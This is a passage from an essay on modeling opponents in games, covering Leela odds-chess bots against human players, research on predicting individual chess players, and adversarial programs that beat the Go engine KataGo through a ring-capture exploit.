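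Suppose the limit in the invented example is 10 visits, and nine of the first ten visits after the trap go to natural-looking replies and one goes to the correct reply. An ordinary search soon finds how good the correct reply is and keeps returning to it, so its estimate for the trap falls towards 10% and it plays the safe move. Search-contempt keeps giving the correct reply one chance in ten, so its estimate stays at 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 10% = 64% and it sets the trap. The limit therefore controls how carefully the imagined opponent looks before moving, without restricting how long the machine can search its own moves.

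Joshi tested the two searches at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search: games won | Search-contempt: games won |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.43% | 36.76% |
| 800 | 35.25% | 57.81% |
| 20,000 | 25.40% | 81.73% |

Looking further ahead helped the ordinary search up to a point, because it found more of its own tactics. Beyond that point, it improved the opponent's assumed replies more than the program's own play. At 20,000 positions, the calculations were more accurate as chess analysis but worse as predictions of this opponent. The program chose moves suited to a much stronger player than the one it faced, rejected traps that would have worked, and won fewer games than it did at 800 positions.

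Before search-contempt, the volunteers dealt with this by limiting how many positions the bots could search. The best limit was about 800 at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds. It was lowest for the largest handicap, presumably because a side that is further behind depends more on its opponent's mistakes.

As in rock-paper-scissors, the gain was smaller against live people than against a fixed opponent. In the test, the best result with search-contempt was about 370 rating points above the best ordinary result, if the percentages are read as scores. Joshi reports that the bots gained around 150 points against humans online, enough to turn an even match into one where the machine takes 70% of the points. People may have resembled the frozen model less than the test opponent did.

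Assuming that the opponent is weak also leads to worse play when the opponent is not. Joshi had the program play itself from the normal starting position, examining 1,000 positions per move, with each side assuming the other was fallible. With a very high limit, most games were draws. As the limit fell, both sides made more moves that were good only against a weak opponent, and below a limit of about five, wins and losses outnumbered draws.

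The volunteers have since mixed the two searches. McGowan explains that part of the effort now goes to an ordinary search, which catches most of the blunders that a very careless imagined opponent would fail to punish. The rest samples from the frozen replies, and its share grows as the search goes on. A long search still finds the refutations of its own tricks. One remedy he mentions is to give the imagined human a small search at every position, without access to the main search's findings. Kaufman has also had the bots examine more positions once the game is no longer objectively lost, because a mistake could then make it lost again.

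### Results against people

The table gives the best-documented matches. "3 + 2" means three minutes for the game plus two seconds per move. Leela usually took a second or two per move, even when its opponent had an hour or more.

| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Human's time | Leela's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 + 10 | 83% of 18 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin | Classical | 44% of 8 |
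| Knight | Fabiano Caruana | 3 + 2 | 94% of 9 |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 + 2 | 88% of 16 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 + 2 | 68% of 14 |
| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem | 90 + 30 | 71% of 31 |
| Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 + 1 | 41% of 34 |

Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, played the bots at three handicaps in 2025. He drew a match at queen odds in bullet chess, where each side has about a minute. At knight odds he won the first of 16 games, drew two and lost the other 13, including ten in a row. Kaufman (2025) reports in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that he had meant to play only three games but kept going in the hope of a second win. He scored 12.5%, while other players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version, without a win.

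Nakamura lost 9.5 to 4.5 at rook odds. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, writes that he expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference. Nakamura also had the first move in eight of the fourteen games, although the side giving odds normally moves first. Kaufman had upgraded the computer between the two matches, but he doubts that this mattered much.

In November 2025, 19 strong players played the bots in Jerusalem at a classical time limit of 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. They entered their moves online but mostly thought over real boards, and the organisers offered prize money for wins and draws. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 of the 31 games at rook odds, against opponents with an average rating of 2166. It was playing up to twelve games at once on one home computer. On the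 scale used earlier, Leela averaged a payoff of 0.42 from a game worth −1, so it gained 1.42 out of a possible 2 from its opponents' mistakes.

Those opponents were good club players and masters. According to the same account, they lost mostly in complicated tactics that a master can usually work out with enough time, and seldom through obvious blunders. Leela kept the position so complex that they eventually overlooked something, after which the game was close and small errors decided it.

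No one in Jerusalem beat Leela at rook odds without scoring at least 97% accuracy on Lichess's measure, and some players lost with 90–92%. Lichess bases accuracy on how much each move reduces a player's winning chances, so someone who starts a rook ahead and stays far ahead will score high almost by definition. That makes the 97% a little less impressive than it sounds, but the results still show that the human could make few mistakes and still win.

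Early in 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could beat the bot over 30 games when it gave up its queen for a knight. The time limit was at first three minutes with no extra time per move, or the equivalent. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela took over 86% of the points in the first 300 games, so Kaufman added a second per move. Grandmasters and international masters played more than 400 games at the new limit. Only Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, came out ahead, winning 20 to 14 after a losing first day. The international master Felix Xie did next best, losing 25 to 32.

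Xiong's margin is not decisive either, because a player exactly matched with the bot would score at least 20 out of 34 nearly one time in five if there were no draws. Xiong credited his result to practice. He had played many one-minute games against the queen-odds bots, so he was learning about his opponent while the bot's model of him stayed the same. Kaufman then offered the same prize, starting on 21 March 2026, to anyone who could beat the bot at two knights' odds. He expected winning to again take a player of about Xiong's strength.

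### What the clock does to the human

Many of these games were very fast. Whittington, a chess programmer since 1980, objected in *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026) that such results prove nothing, because anyone can miss a simple threat with seconds left. He asked for games of at least half an hour. Kaufman replied that titled players are much harder to recruit for long games and that computer cheating is harder to detect in them, but he agreed that the bots would perform several hundred rating points worse at long time limits.

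In rook-odds blitz games at 3 + 2, the bot scored 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses against grandmasters in the world's top 50, the expected result for a player rated 2909. At the same odds in Jerusalem, it performed like a player rated 2321. Kaufman notes that this gap of about 600 points is only somewhat larger than the usual estimate that people play around 500 points worse in blitz. The extra 100 points could easily be an accident, because the players and conditions differed and the Jerusalem players were mostly young and probably better than their ratings.

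Even one extra second per move can visibly affect results when the handicap is large. In *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, a discussion with Blass (2025), Kaufman reported that the queen-odds bot won 338 games, drew 50 and lost 58 with one minute each and no added time, against players rated over 3000 at that speed on Lichess. With one more second per move, the best players could win more games than they lost. In the queen-for-knight challenge, the extra second lowered the bot's rating by more than 100 points, although most people playing at the slower speed had also practised at the faster one. Beating the bot took more than 70 moves on average, so the extra second would add more than a minute to a player's initial three over a game of that length.

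Benjamin, who had worked for IBM on Deep Blue's 1997 match against Garry Kasparov, beat Leela at knight odds and classical speed in January 2025, with two wins, one loss and five draws. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Naphth, 2025) gives Leela's initial limit as 20,000 positions a move. Benjamin won the first two games. After the third, the operators raised the limit to 30,000, and Leela won one of the remaining five games and drew the rest. Kaufman said Leela's better results after the change could be a coincidence. He guessed that knight odds would be about fair against Nakamura at 10 minutes plus 5 seconds a move.

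In the first section's terms, the clock changes the human's strategy. Someone with 90 minutes makes fewer mistakes than the same person with three, so they are less exploitable, and predicting them better cannot win back points for mistakes they no longer make. A superintelligence trying to win at a large handicap would gain a great deal from a fast time limit, but in a closed game the rules set the limit.

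Sadler's figures for one month of knight odds seem to contradict this, because extra time apparently didn't help the humans. The bot scored 92.5% in bullet, 91.7% in blitz and 93.4% in rapid. But only 61 of the games were rapid, and different people played at each speed, so stronger players may well have preferred the fast games.

### Who plays, and who stops

Most of the million games come from people who chose their own handicap and stopped when they liked. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of games at handicaps of two or more pieces, suggests that people who begin to win consistently move to a harder handicap or stop, while people who keep losing find it interesting and continue. Leela also moves quickly, and its opponents tend to copy its pace. One reader added that people resign sooner than they would against a person because the games are unrated and the bot always accepts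 a rematch. The writer thinks these effects inflate the bot's apparent rating by perhaps a couple of hundred points. One user with over a thousand games distorted the results for a whole rating group.

The prize matches and the Jerusalem event avoid most of these problems, and the bots still did well in them. Strong players with plenty of time beat the bots or held them to smaller margins, usually by simplifying the position. In Jerusalem, humans won five games at rook odds, mostly by finding clever ways into winning endgames, which is titotal's method at a much higher level.

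When few pieces are left, the machine has fewer possible moves and the human can check each one. One reader in the same discussion of LeelaPieceOdds had played perhaps fifteen ordinary games of chess in his life. He played the bot when it started without its bishops and knights, and won after about nine games. He wrote that once he had traded some of the remaining pieces, he could look at each of Leela's possible moves and make sure he was safe.

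### Human mistakes, or anyone's

The bots' knowledge of people may explain only part of their advantage over Stockfish. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* gives examples that seem to show this knowledge at work. Leela will retreat a knight to avoid an exchange even when that worsens its position, and it aims for strange pawn structures that human players have little experience with. An opponent of Leela's own strength would probably punish the retreat.

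Kaufman disagrees in part. When a forum user wrote that such play works well against humans but probably not against engines, he answered that avoiding even exchanges is right against anybody, since being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4. In the team's tests, the odds bots did far better than normal engines against programs trained on human games. He believes the advantage is smaller against conventional engines but still clear. If he is right, some of what the bots have learned applies to any opponent who makes mistakes, and only the rest is specific to people. No published test measures the two parts separately.

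Both parts belong to a model of opponents in general. The bots use the same network and search settings against every opponent, and in several cases they have lost points as a result.

### The wrong typical opponent

The bots often let weaker players draw early. Leela plays as if its opponent were strong enough to score 50% at the handicap. If the opening goes well for the human, the bot's expected score from playing on falls below half, so it allows the human to force a draw by repeating moves. Strong players often decline and play for a win, while weaker players accept, even though many of them would have lost.

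Suppose a player for whom the handicap is fair would score 70% from such a position. Leela should then take a draw, which gives it 50% instead of the 30% it would average by playing on. Against someone who would score only 30% from there, Leela would average 70% by playing on, so a draw loses it 20% of a point. Participants in the queen-for-knight challenge also noticed this and found draws fairly easy to get.

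In Jerusalem the bot performed at 2417 against titled players and, by the same calculation, at about 2200 against everyone else. The Leela Chess Zero project says this pattern is normal for these bots. The event gives little support to an explanation based on draws, because untitled players drew 3 of their 14 games and titled players drew 5 of their 17. Even if Leela had won the three games that untitled players drew, it would have performed at about 2330 against them. With so few games, much of the difference may be luck.

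The bot would need only the opponent's rating, which Lichess displays, to correct this fault. A separate population model for each level of player would be enough.

Other opponents are unusual in ways that a rating doesn't reveal. After Nakamura's rook-odds match, Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, an amateur who enjoys playing against computers, drew three games with the same bot at the same speed. He locked the pawns together across the board, then moved his king back and forth. The first game ended by repetition on move 31, and the others lasted 85 and 125 moves. Leela had trained against imitation players that learned from people who mostly try to win. A machine that kept a record of Restrepo's play would have had evidence by the second game that he was content to wait. It could have tried to keep the pawns mobile from the start, although that might not have been enough without a rook.

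*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* points out that the bot could in principle study a particular player's old games to model their likely mistakes more accurately. The writer expects moderate improvements from changes like this and from more search. Nobody has reported trying it at odds, but the existing scores limit how much it could add. At knight odds in blitz, the bot already took 96% of the points from players in the world's top 50, so a perfect model of each player could add at most 4 percentage points. In Jerusalem it could have added up to 29 points, and against Xiong up to 59. An individual model would help most against opponents like these, who make so few mistakes that the bot has to predict where they will occur.

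## Predicting one named person: what an individual model adds

Nobody seems to have measured how much better LeelaQueenOdds, a chess bot that starts without its queen, would do against a particular person if it were trained on a model of that person. But researchers have measured how much better a program predicts one player's moves after being trained on that player's past games, and the gain is usually a few percentage points at best.

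### Predicting the typical player

Maia, some of whose networks helped train the odds bots, predicts the moves people play instead of looking for the best ones. Its first version, from 2020, had nine networks, one for each hundred rating points from 1100 to 1900. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that it predicts the exact move up to 53% of the time. Versions of Leela and Stockfish, which look for good moves, match the human's choice about 43% and 38% of the time. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) adds that Maia does not search ahead, because searching made it worse at predicting people.

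Later models do better. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them on 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games. The test excluded the opening moves, which are easy to memorise, and all positions after a player's clock first fell below 30 seconds.

| Population model | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Maia (2020) | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 (2024) | 52.0% |
| Allie, with search (2025) | 55.9% |
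| Maia-3 (2026) | 57.1% |

Stronger players are slightly easier to predict. In *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025), Maia-2 predicted the move correctly 50.1% of the time for players rated up to 1600, 51.6% for those between 1600 and 2000, and 53.6% for those above 2000. No model could reach 100%, because even the same player will not always choose the same move in the same position (*Maia-2*, 2024).

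These models already predict many mistakes. When someone makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving their queen to be taken, the first Maia predicts that exact move more than a quarter of the time. But each Maia network plays better than the people it learned from. Anderson and colleagues compare playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose personal mistakes tend to average out. A model of one player would have to reproduce that player's personal mistakes.

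### Fitting the model to one player

In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020), McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues retrained Maia separately for each of 400 Lichess players with average ratings between 1000 and 2000. They used 80% of each player's games for training and tested on games the network had not seen, ignoring the first five moves by each side. The table compares the retrained networks with the ordinary Maia network closest to each player's rating.

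| Player's past games | Nearest ordinary Maia | Maia retrained on the player |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

Retraining on 1,000 games made the predictions worse, probably because the network learned chance patterns in those games. Retraining on 40,000 games made them 5.2 percentage points more accurate. Tang and colleagues estimate that 5,000 games take about 1,000 hours to play, and fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many.

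By the fifteenth move, almost none of the test positions had occurred in the player's training games, but the individual models were still clearly ahead, so the gain did not come only from memorised openings. They also predicted moves of every quality better, from the best available to serious blunders.

Tang and colleagues found a way to use much shorter records. Their program, Maia4All, represents each player by a list of numbers that adjusts a shared network, and it learns in three steps:

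1. It trains on players with long records, spread evenly over the rating range, so that the shared network learns how individuals differ.
2. Given a few games by a new player, a second network works out which of those players the newcomer most resembles. The newcomer's list starts as a weighted average of theirs.
3. The program then adjusts the newcomer's list, and nothing else, to fit the newcomer's own moves.

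With 20 games by the new player, it predicted 53.2% of later moves, compared with 51.5% for Maia-2. With 500 games it reached 53.7%, so 25 times as many games added only about half a point. Much of the benefit came from the second step. Before any fitting to the newcomer's own moves, the borrowed numbers predicted 1.6 points better than numbers based only on the newcomer's rating. In effect, the program had placed the player in a smaller, more suitable population.

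### Small gains against strong players

Individual models have added less for the best players. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) fitted Maia-2 to 16 leading players of the past, including Fischer, Karpov and Kasparov. Average accuracy in predicting their moves rose from 45.0% to 45.5%. The largest gain was 1.4 points, for Alekhine, while accuracy fell very slightly for Capablanca, Korchnoi and Larsen. The average gain may partly reflect changes in opening theory, because the players came from different eras and Maia-2 was trained on modern online games.

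*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) started from the much better Maia-3 and measured the gain by log loss. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the move actually played, so it is high when a confident prediction is wrong. For 3,922 players rated between 1000 and 2500, adding a list of 32 numbers for each player reduced the average log loss by 1.1%. If a population model gives the played move a probability of 30%, a reduction of that size raises it to about 30.4%.

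The gain was 1.39% for the weakest players, rated between 1000 and 1250, and fell to 0.28% just below 2500. It rose again to between 1.1% and 1.5% above 2900, but Carlson thinks this rise partly reflects skill. Maia-3 is unreliable at distinguishing ratings above 2600, so the personal numbers also had to encode each player's strength.

For players rated above 3000, calculation improved predictions far more than knowing who the player was. In blitz games, Carlson's program raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%, mostly by using Stockfish's assessments of the likely moves. Adding the player's identity contributed another 0.2 points. These players often calculate correctly, so a program that works out which moves fail can predict them better without knowing who they are.

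Carlson's result may understate what an individual model can do, because adding 32 numbers to a fixed network can capture much less about a person than retraining a whole network on 40,000 games. But Maia-3 may already infer, from rating and recent moves, some of what the retrained networks learned about their players. It predicts 5.5 points better than the first Maia without studying anyone individually. Retraining all of Maia-3 on one person's complete record would help separate these two explanations, but nobody has done it yet.

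Individual models have therefore added the least for strong players, apart from the unclear results above 2900. Strong players are also the opponents against whom an odds bot has the most room to improve its score.

### From a better prediction to a better move

Five extra points of accuracy earn the machine a tenth of a penny a round in matching pennies, but in chess they help only if they change its move. In the trap described in the section on odds chess, the machine scores 10% if the human finds the right reply and 70% otherwise, while the safe alternative scores 20%. If a population model gives this human a 50% chance of finding the reply and an individual model correctly gives 55%, the machine sets the trap either way and gains nothing from the better estimate.

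The individual model is more useful when the machine has two such traps to choose from. Players of this rating might find the reply to each half the time, while this player finds the first reply 70% of the time and the second only 30%. A machine with only a population model has no reason to prefer either trap and scores 40% on average, while one with the individual model picks the second and scores 52%. A few choices like this could matter a great deal in a game but barely affect an average over all moves, because most moves are routine.

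A player can also be predictable without being exploitable, because knowing in advance that someone will play the best move does not help to beat them. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (Omi, Caccia and colleagues, 2025) describes models of 47,864 Lichess players, with accuracy ranging from 45% for the least predictable player to 69% for the most. Some of the moves in that 69% may be excellent, since both the ordinary and the retrained Maia networks predict good moves more accurately than bad ones.

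Individual models are more promising for openings. Chess players have always prepared for particular opponents by studying which openings they choose. In *Amadeus*, Hanna (2026) tested how much of this a program can learn, using eight elite players, including Carlsen, Nakamura and Caruana. Hanna fitted a model to each player's games against players outside the group, had the models play one another, and compared the results with 1,609 real games between the eight.

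One method brought the mix of openings much closer to the real one. On a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap, the average distance fell from 0.555 to 0.437. The mix of wins, draws and losses came no closer, staying at 0.163. A second method improved the results slightly, from 0.164 to 0.150, but hardly changed the openings. Some of the improvement in openings may be an artefact of having only 25 to 131 real games for each pair. Still, the first method seems to have learned what the players like to play without learning much about whom they beat. (The models played only other models, never the people themselves.)

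### Why recognising someone is easier

The same individual models can also tell players apart. McIlroy-Young and colleagues took 100 games by one of their 400 players, ran all 400 models on them, and picked the model that predicted the most moves. This identified the right player 98% of the time, compared with 0.25% for random guessing.

| Games available | All moves | After the first 5 moves by each side | After the first 15 moves by each side |
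|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 47% | 11% |
| 30 | 94% | 81% | 26% |
| 100 | 98% | 95% | 55% |

Openings clearly do a lot to identify a player, but with 100 games, the later moves alone were enough to identify more than half of the players. Omi and colleagues used a different method, which compares the lists of numbers that represent players. With 100 games, it picked the right player out of all 47,864 with 94.4% accuracy.

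A small advantage on each move is enough to pick out the right model over many games. If the right model predicts 55% of a player's moves and each wrong one predicts 50%, the right model will lead each wrong one by an average of two moves after a game with 40 predicted moves. If the models' errors are independent, the standard deviation of that lead is about 4.5 moves, so one game is weak evidence. After 100 games, the average lead is 200 moves and the standard deviation is about 45. The right model is then almost certain to be ahead of any particular wrong one, although it still gets nearly half of the moves wrong.

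McIlroy-Young and colleagues also prove a limit on how many moves this takes. With n players, wrong models that are right with probability p of at least 0.5, and a right model that is right with probability p(1 + ε), the number of moves m is large enough to identify the player with probability 1 − δ if

m > (24/ε²) × [ln n + ln(1/δ)].

For 400 players, 50% against 55% accuracy (ε = 0.1) and a 90% chance of success, the formula gives about 19,900 moves. This is a cautious guarantee, and in practice a fifth as many were enough. The required number of moves grows only with the logarithm of the number of players, so going from 400 players to 47,864 requires only about 58% more moves.

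In the extreme case of Hanna's elite players, a player's own model gave each actual move a probability only about 0.4% higher, in relative terms, than another player's model did. Yet the player's own model was the best fit to a large set of unseen moves for all eight players. Someone trying to recognise Carlsen can add up this small difference over thousands of moves, but someone trying to beat him has to use it one move at a time.

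Recognising a player is also simpler than predicting a move, because the program only has to choose from a fixed list of people. To predict a move, it must work out what one of them will do in a position that has probably never occurred before. With 20 games by a player, Tang and colleagues' matching network identified the player among 1,100 candidates 89% of the time. The same 20 games improved the prediction of a new player's moves by less than two points. An earlier method, in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (2022), recognises players but cannot predict moves.

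When McIlroy-Young and colleagues used only blunders, defined as moves that cut the player's winning chances by more than 10 percentage points, accuracy rose from 98.3% to 98.9%. This shows that people blunder in their own ways, which could help a machine exploit personal weaknesses. But the researchers selected the blunders after the games. An opponent has to predict during the game that a blunder is coming, and which one, early enough to steer towards it.

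### Copies of people outside chess

Chess positions rarely recur, so game records cannot show how often players would repeat their own choices. Survey researchers can ask a person the same question twice, and the rate at which the answers match gives them a natural ceiling for the accuracy of a model of that person.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each for *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. They gave each transcript to a language model, which answered questions as that person. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart. The model's answers matched people's survey answers 85% as often as the people matched their own earlier answers. According to Hanna, a later version that combined interviews with surveys reached 86%.

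Much of the 85% score comes from knowledge of people in general. Copies given only demographic facts, such as age, sex and political views, scored roughly 71%, so the interview added about 14 points and closed about half of the remaining gap to the person's own consistency. That is still a larger gain than any of the chess models achieved, perhaps because a two-hour interview covers many of the same subjects as a social survey.

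The copies did less well in economic games, which included the prisoner's dilemma and games about sharing or entrusting money. Park and colleagues divided the correlation between the copies' choices and the people's by the correlation between the people's own choices on the two occasions, and got 0.66. This cannot be compared directly with the survey figure, which is a ratio of matching answers, but it suggests that talking to people about their lives reveals less about how they will play than about how they will answer surveys. The games were also one-off decisions for small stakes, with no opponent trying to exploit the prediction.

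*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a language model trained on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, many of them involving gambling or learning from rewards. Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than most of the specialised models that psychologists had built for each task. It predicts a person's next choice from what they have done so far in the current experiment, without a stored profile of them, so it is a population model that adapts as it goes. A superintelligence playing a stranger would probably start in much the same way.

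### How long a model stays accurate

A model trained on a person's past games can become outdated as their play changes, but so far this has mattered less than one might expect. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also tested their models on games from the month after the training data ended and found essentially the same results. Carlson fitted each model to the earlier part of a player's record and tested it on the last 15%, so those gains also lasted for some time. However, McIlroy-Young and colleagues had selected players with stable ratings and at least a year on Lichess. A model of a beginner who is taking lessons would presumably become outdated much faster.

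People also change within a game, as they tire, run short of time or follow a plan. In *Otter*, Tarun Kumar S (2026) added the last 20 moves to a population model that saw only the current position, which raised its accuracy by 5.2 points. Adding the time control and the clock raised it by another 2.4, to 55.2%. The last few moves help partly because they show what both sides are trying to do, which is separate from the player's state of mind. Monroe and colleagues found that the previous seven positions helped Maia-3 substantially, but that going back 31 brought no significant further gain.

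On these figures, how someone has played in the last few minutes can help predict them more than thousands of their old games. The comparison is rough because the position-only version of Otter was a weak baseline, at about 47.6%. Any opponent at the board can see the recent moves and the clock, so this information gives no special advantage to a machine that has studied the person beforehand.

None of these studies involved players who knew that someone was using a model against them. In rock-paper-scissors, people changed their play when they started losing, and chess players can do the same. A player who keeps losing in one opening can switch to another the next day, which would make much of their game record useless, because the models capture openings best. Other habits are harder to drop, and a player who knows they overlook backward knight moves may still overlook them.

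### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have used an individual model of a chess player to beat that player. The counting programs for matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors beat their human opponents, but the results do not show how much of that success came from individual habits. McIlroy-Young and colleagues mention that someone could practise against a model of a particular opponent to improve their chances of winning, but they did not test this. They also remark that predicting an opponent's next move is less effective than knowing the best move.

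The tools for a test already exist. As a reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* points out, Leela's odds bots use networks that imitate people only in training, not during a game. An experimenter could therefore replace the imitator with a model of one player, retrain the bot, and leave everything else alone. The participants would need long online records, and each would play at a handicap where the ordinary bot scores about 50%, so that there is room to improve. Each would then face three versions of the bot, in random order and without knowing which was which:

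1. One that had trained against a population model for the player's rating.
2. One that had trained against a model of the player.
3. One that had trained against a model of a different player with the same rating.

All three versions would have to be given the same amount of training and search. The difference in results between the first two would be the gain from the individual model. The third would show whether that gain depends on modeling the right person, or whether training against any single player's quirks makes the bot better at odds chess.

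Detecting a small gain would take many games. If draws are rare and the bot's score rises from 50% to 55%, an experimenter needs nearly 1,600 games with each version for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. For a rise to 60%, about 400 would be enough. One person could hardly play 1,600 games with each version without getting used to the bot, but 50 people could play about 32 each. Many people already play these bots, so recruiting 50 seems feasible.

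The experimenter could also tell half the participants beforehand that one of the bots had studied their games. If the individual model won less against that half, the difference would show how much of its advantage people can remove just by knowing they have been studied.

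## Go: a weak player that beat a superhuman one by studying it

In the odds games, the machine was the stronger player, and its model of human error added to that strength. A weaker player can also exploit a stronger one. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that plays Go like a beginner but, after training against KataGo, a program far stronger than any human, beats it in nearly every game.

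In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19 by 19 grid. The stones never move, but a player can capture a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program. It learned by playing against itself, and it looks ahead with much the same kind of search as Leela, so its strength depends on how many positions it visits before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that without search it plays like a weak professional. They estimate that with 512 visits a move, its rating is more than 600 points above that of the world's top player, who would win about 3% of games against it.

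### Training against a frozen copy

The attacking program started with a random neural network, much smaller than KataGo's, and improved by repeating four steps:

1. It played games against a copy of KataGo that the researchers had frozen, so that KataGo learned nothing from them.
2. Before each move, it searched ahead. Wherever it was KataGo's turn in the search, it ran KataGo's own network on the position and drew a reply with the probabilities that the network gave.
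3. The researchers trained the attacker's network on the attacker's own moves and on the results.
4. Once the attacker won often enough, they gave it a harder opponent. It began with an early, weak version of KataGo, moved on to later ones, and finally met the strongest version with more and more search.

The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the numbers inside it. Running the network gave the attacker a perfect model of how KataGo plays without search and a rougher model of how it plays with search.

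The first attacker exploited a loophole by getting KataGo to pass early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the rules for computer play. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too soon, this attacker lost every game.

They then trained a second attacker against the patched version. The training took about a million games and the equivalent of 2,223 days on one graphics processor, roughly 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The new attacker also beat the unpatched KataGo.

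| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The attacker used only 600 visits a move throughout. At 10 million visits, KataGo would need over an hour for each move on a good home computer.

The same attacker played badly against people. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. He beat the first attacker by more than 250 points, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. The researchers let the public play the second attacker online for a month. After more than 2,300 games, it had a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's rank.

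The attacker was still using KataGo as its model of these human opponents, which probably hurt its play. But Wang and colleagues doubt that a correct model would have made much difference, because the attacks worked poorly even against other versions of KataGo.

### The ring

The second attacker nearly always wins in the same way. It places a small group of stones where KataGo is strong, and KataGo surrounds them with stones that join into a closed ring. The attacker then slowly builds a wall around the ring, often while KataGo plays elsewhere. Finally, the attacker fills the last empty points next to the ring and captures it, which is usually enough to win the game.

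KataGo could escape by capturing the small group inside, since this would give the ring empty points that the attacker could not easily fill. In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo could have saved its ring as late as move 188, and they think someone who had played for only a few months might have found the right move. KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, then drops sharply, often only one move before it loses the ring.

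KataGo's developer, David Wu, has suggested that this may happen because the network counts a group's empty points by passing information from stone to stone. On a ring, the information comes back to where it started, so the network may count the same points several times and judge the ring very safe. Rings are rare in normal games, which would explain why KataGo's training had not corrected the mistake.

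More search helps, but not reliably. Wang and colleagues took five positions in which KataGo, at a million visits, had missed its last chance to win. Even with a billion visits per position, it chose a losing move every time.

The attacker's losses show how much a more accurate model of its opponent can help. It lost nine of 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, and in five of those it had reached a winning position before making a mistake. It had assumed that KataGo would reply without searching. When the researchers had it simulate a ten-visit search for KataGo, it found the right move in two of the five positions. With 100,000 simulated visits, it found the right move in all five.

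### Winning by hand

Kellin Pelrine, another of the researchers, is a strong amateur (6 dan, according to the project's *Game analysis*). He learned the method by studying the attacker's games, then played it without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program on a popular Go server. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each had 100,000 visits a move.

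He then gave the server's program a nine-stone head start and won again. With nine extra stones, a professional would beat any normal opponent, human or machine, almost every time. Mezha.Media quotes Pelrine as saying the method is "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn.

The attacking program did much worse than Pelrine against programs other than KataGo. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program. Both programs misjudge rings, since people have beaten both with the same method. But the attacker still chose its moves by predicting KataGo's replies. Pelrine understood the idea, so he could adapt when his opponent played differently.

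In the terms used for chess, the attacker had an individual model of KataGo. Pelrine had something closer to a population model, a description of one mistake that many Go programs make. The researchers first needed the individual model, because they found the mistake by training the attacker against KataGo alone.

### Attempts at a defence

Wu started adding ring positions to KataGo's training in December 2022, at first in 0.08% of its practice games. By May 2023 the original attacker could no longer beat KataGo when KataGo used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new version, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

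In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested two more defences. First, they trained a version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence, each time against the latest attacker. Second, they built a new program around a transformer, a type of network that can compare distant points on the board directly. KataGo's network mostly combines information from neighbouring points, and they wanted to know whether this made it vulnerable.

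The table shows the share of games that the attackers won. The "old attack" is the most recent one that the program had trained against or, for the transformer, the original attack.

| Defended program | Old attack | New attack, 4,096 visits | New attack, 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0% | 47% | 17.5% (at 100,000) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% | 75% | 56% |
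| After nine rounds | about 3% | 59% | 42% |
| Transformer | 2.5% | – | 78% |

All of these new attacks use rings, though the shapes differ in ways that hardly matter to a human player. Tseng and colleagues also found a different weakness in the December 2023 version, which needlessly gave away two stones in positions where the rule against repetition stopped it from recapturing. That attack won 91% of games at 512 visits. After Wu added examples to the training, it won none of 200 games.

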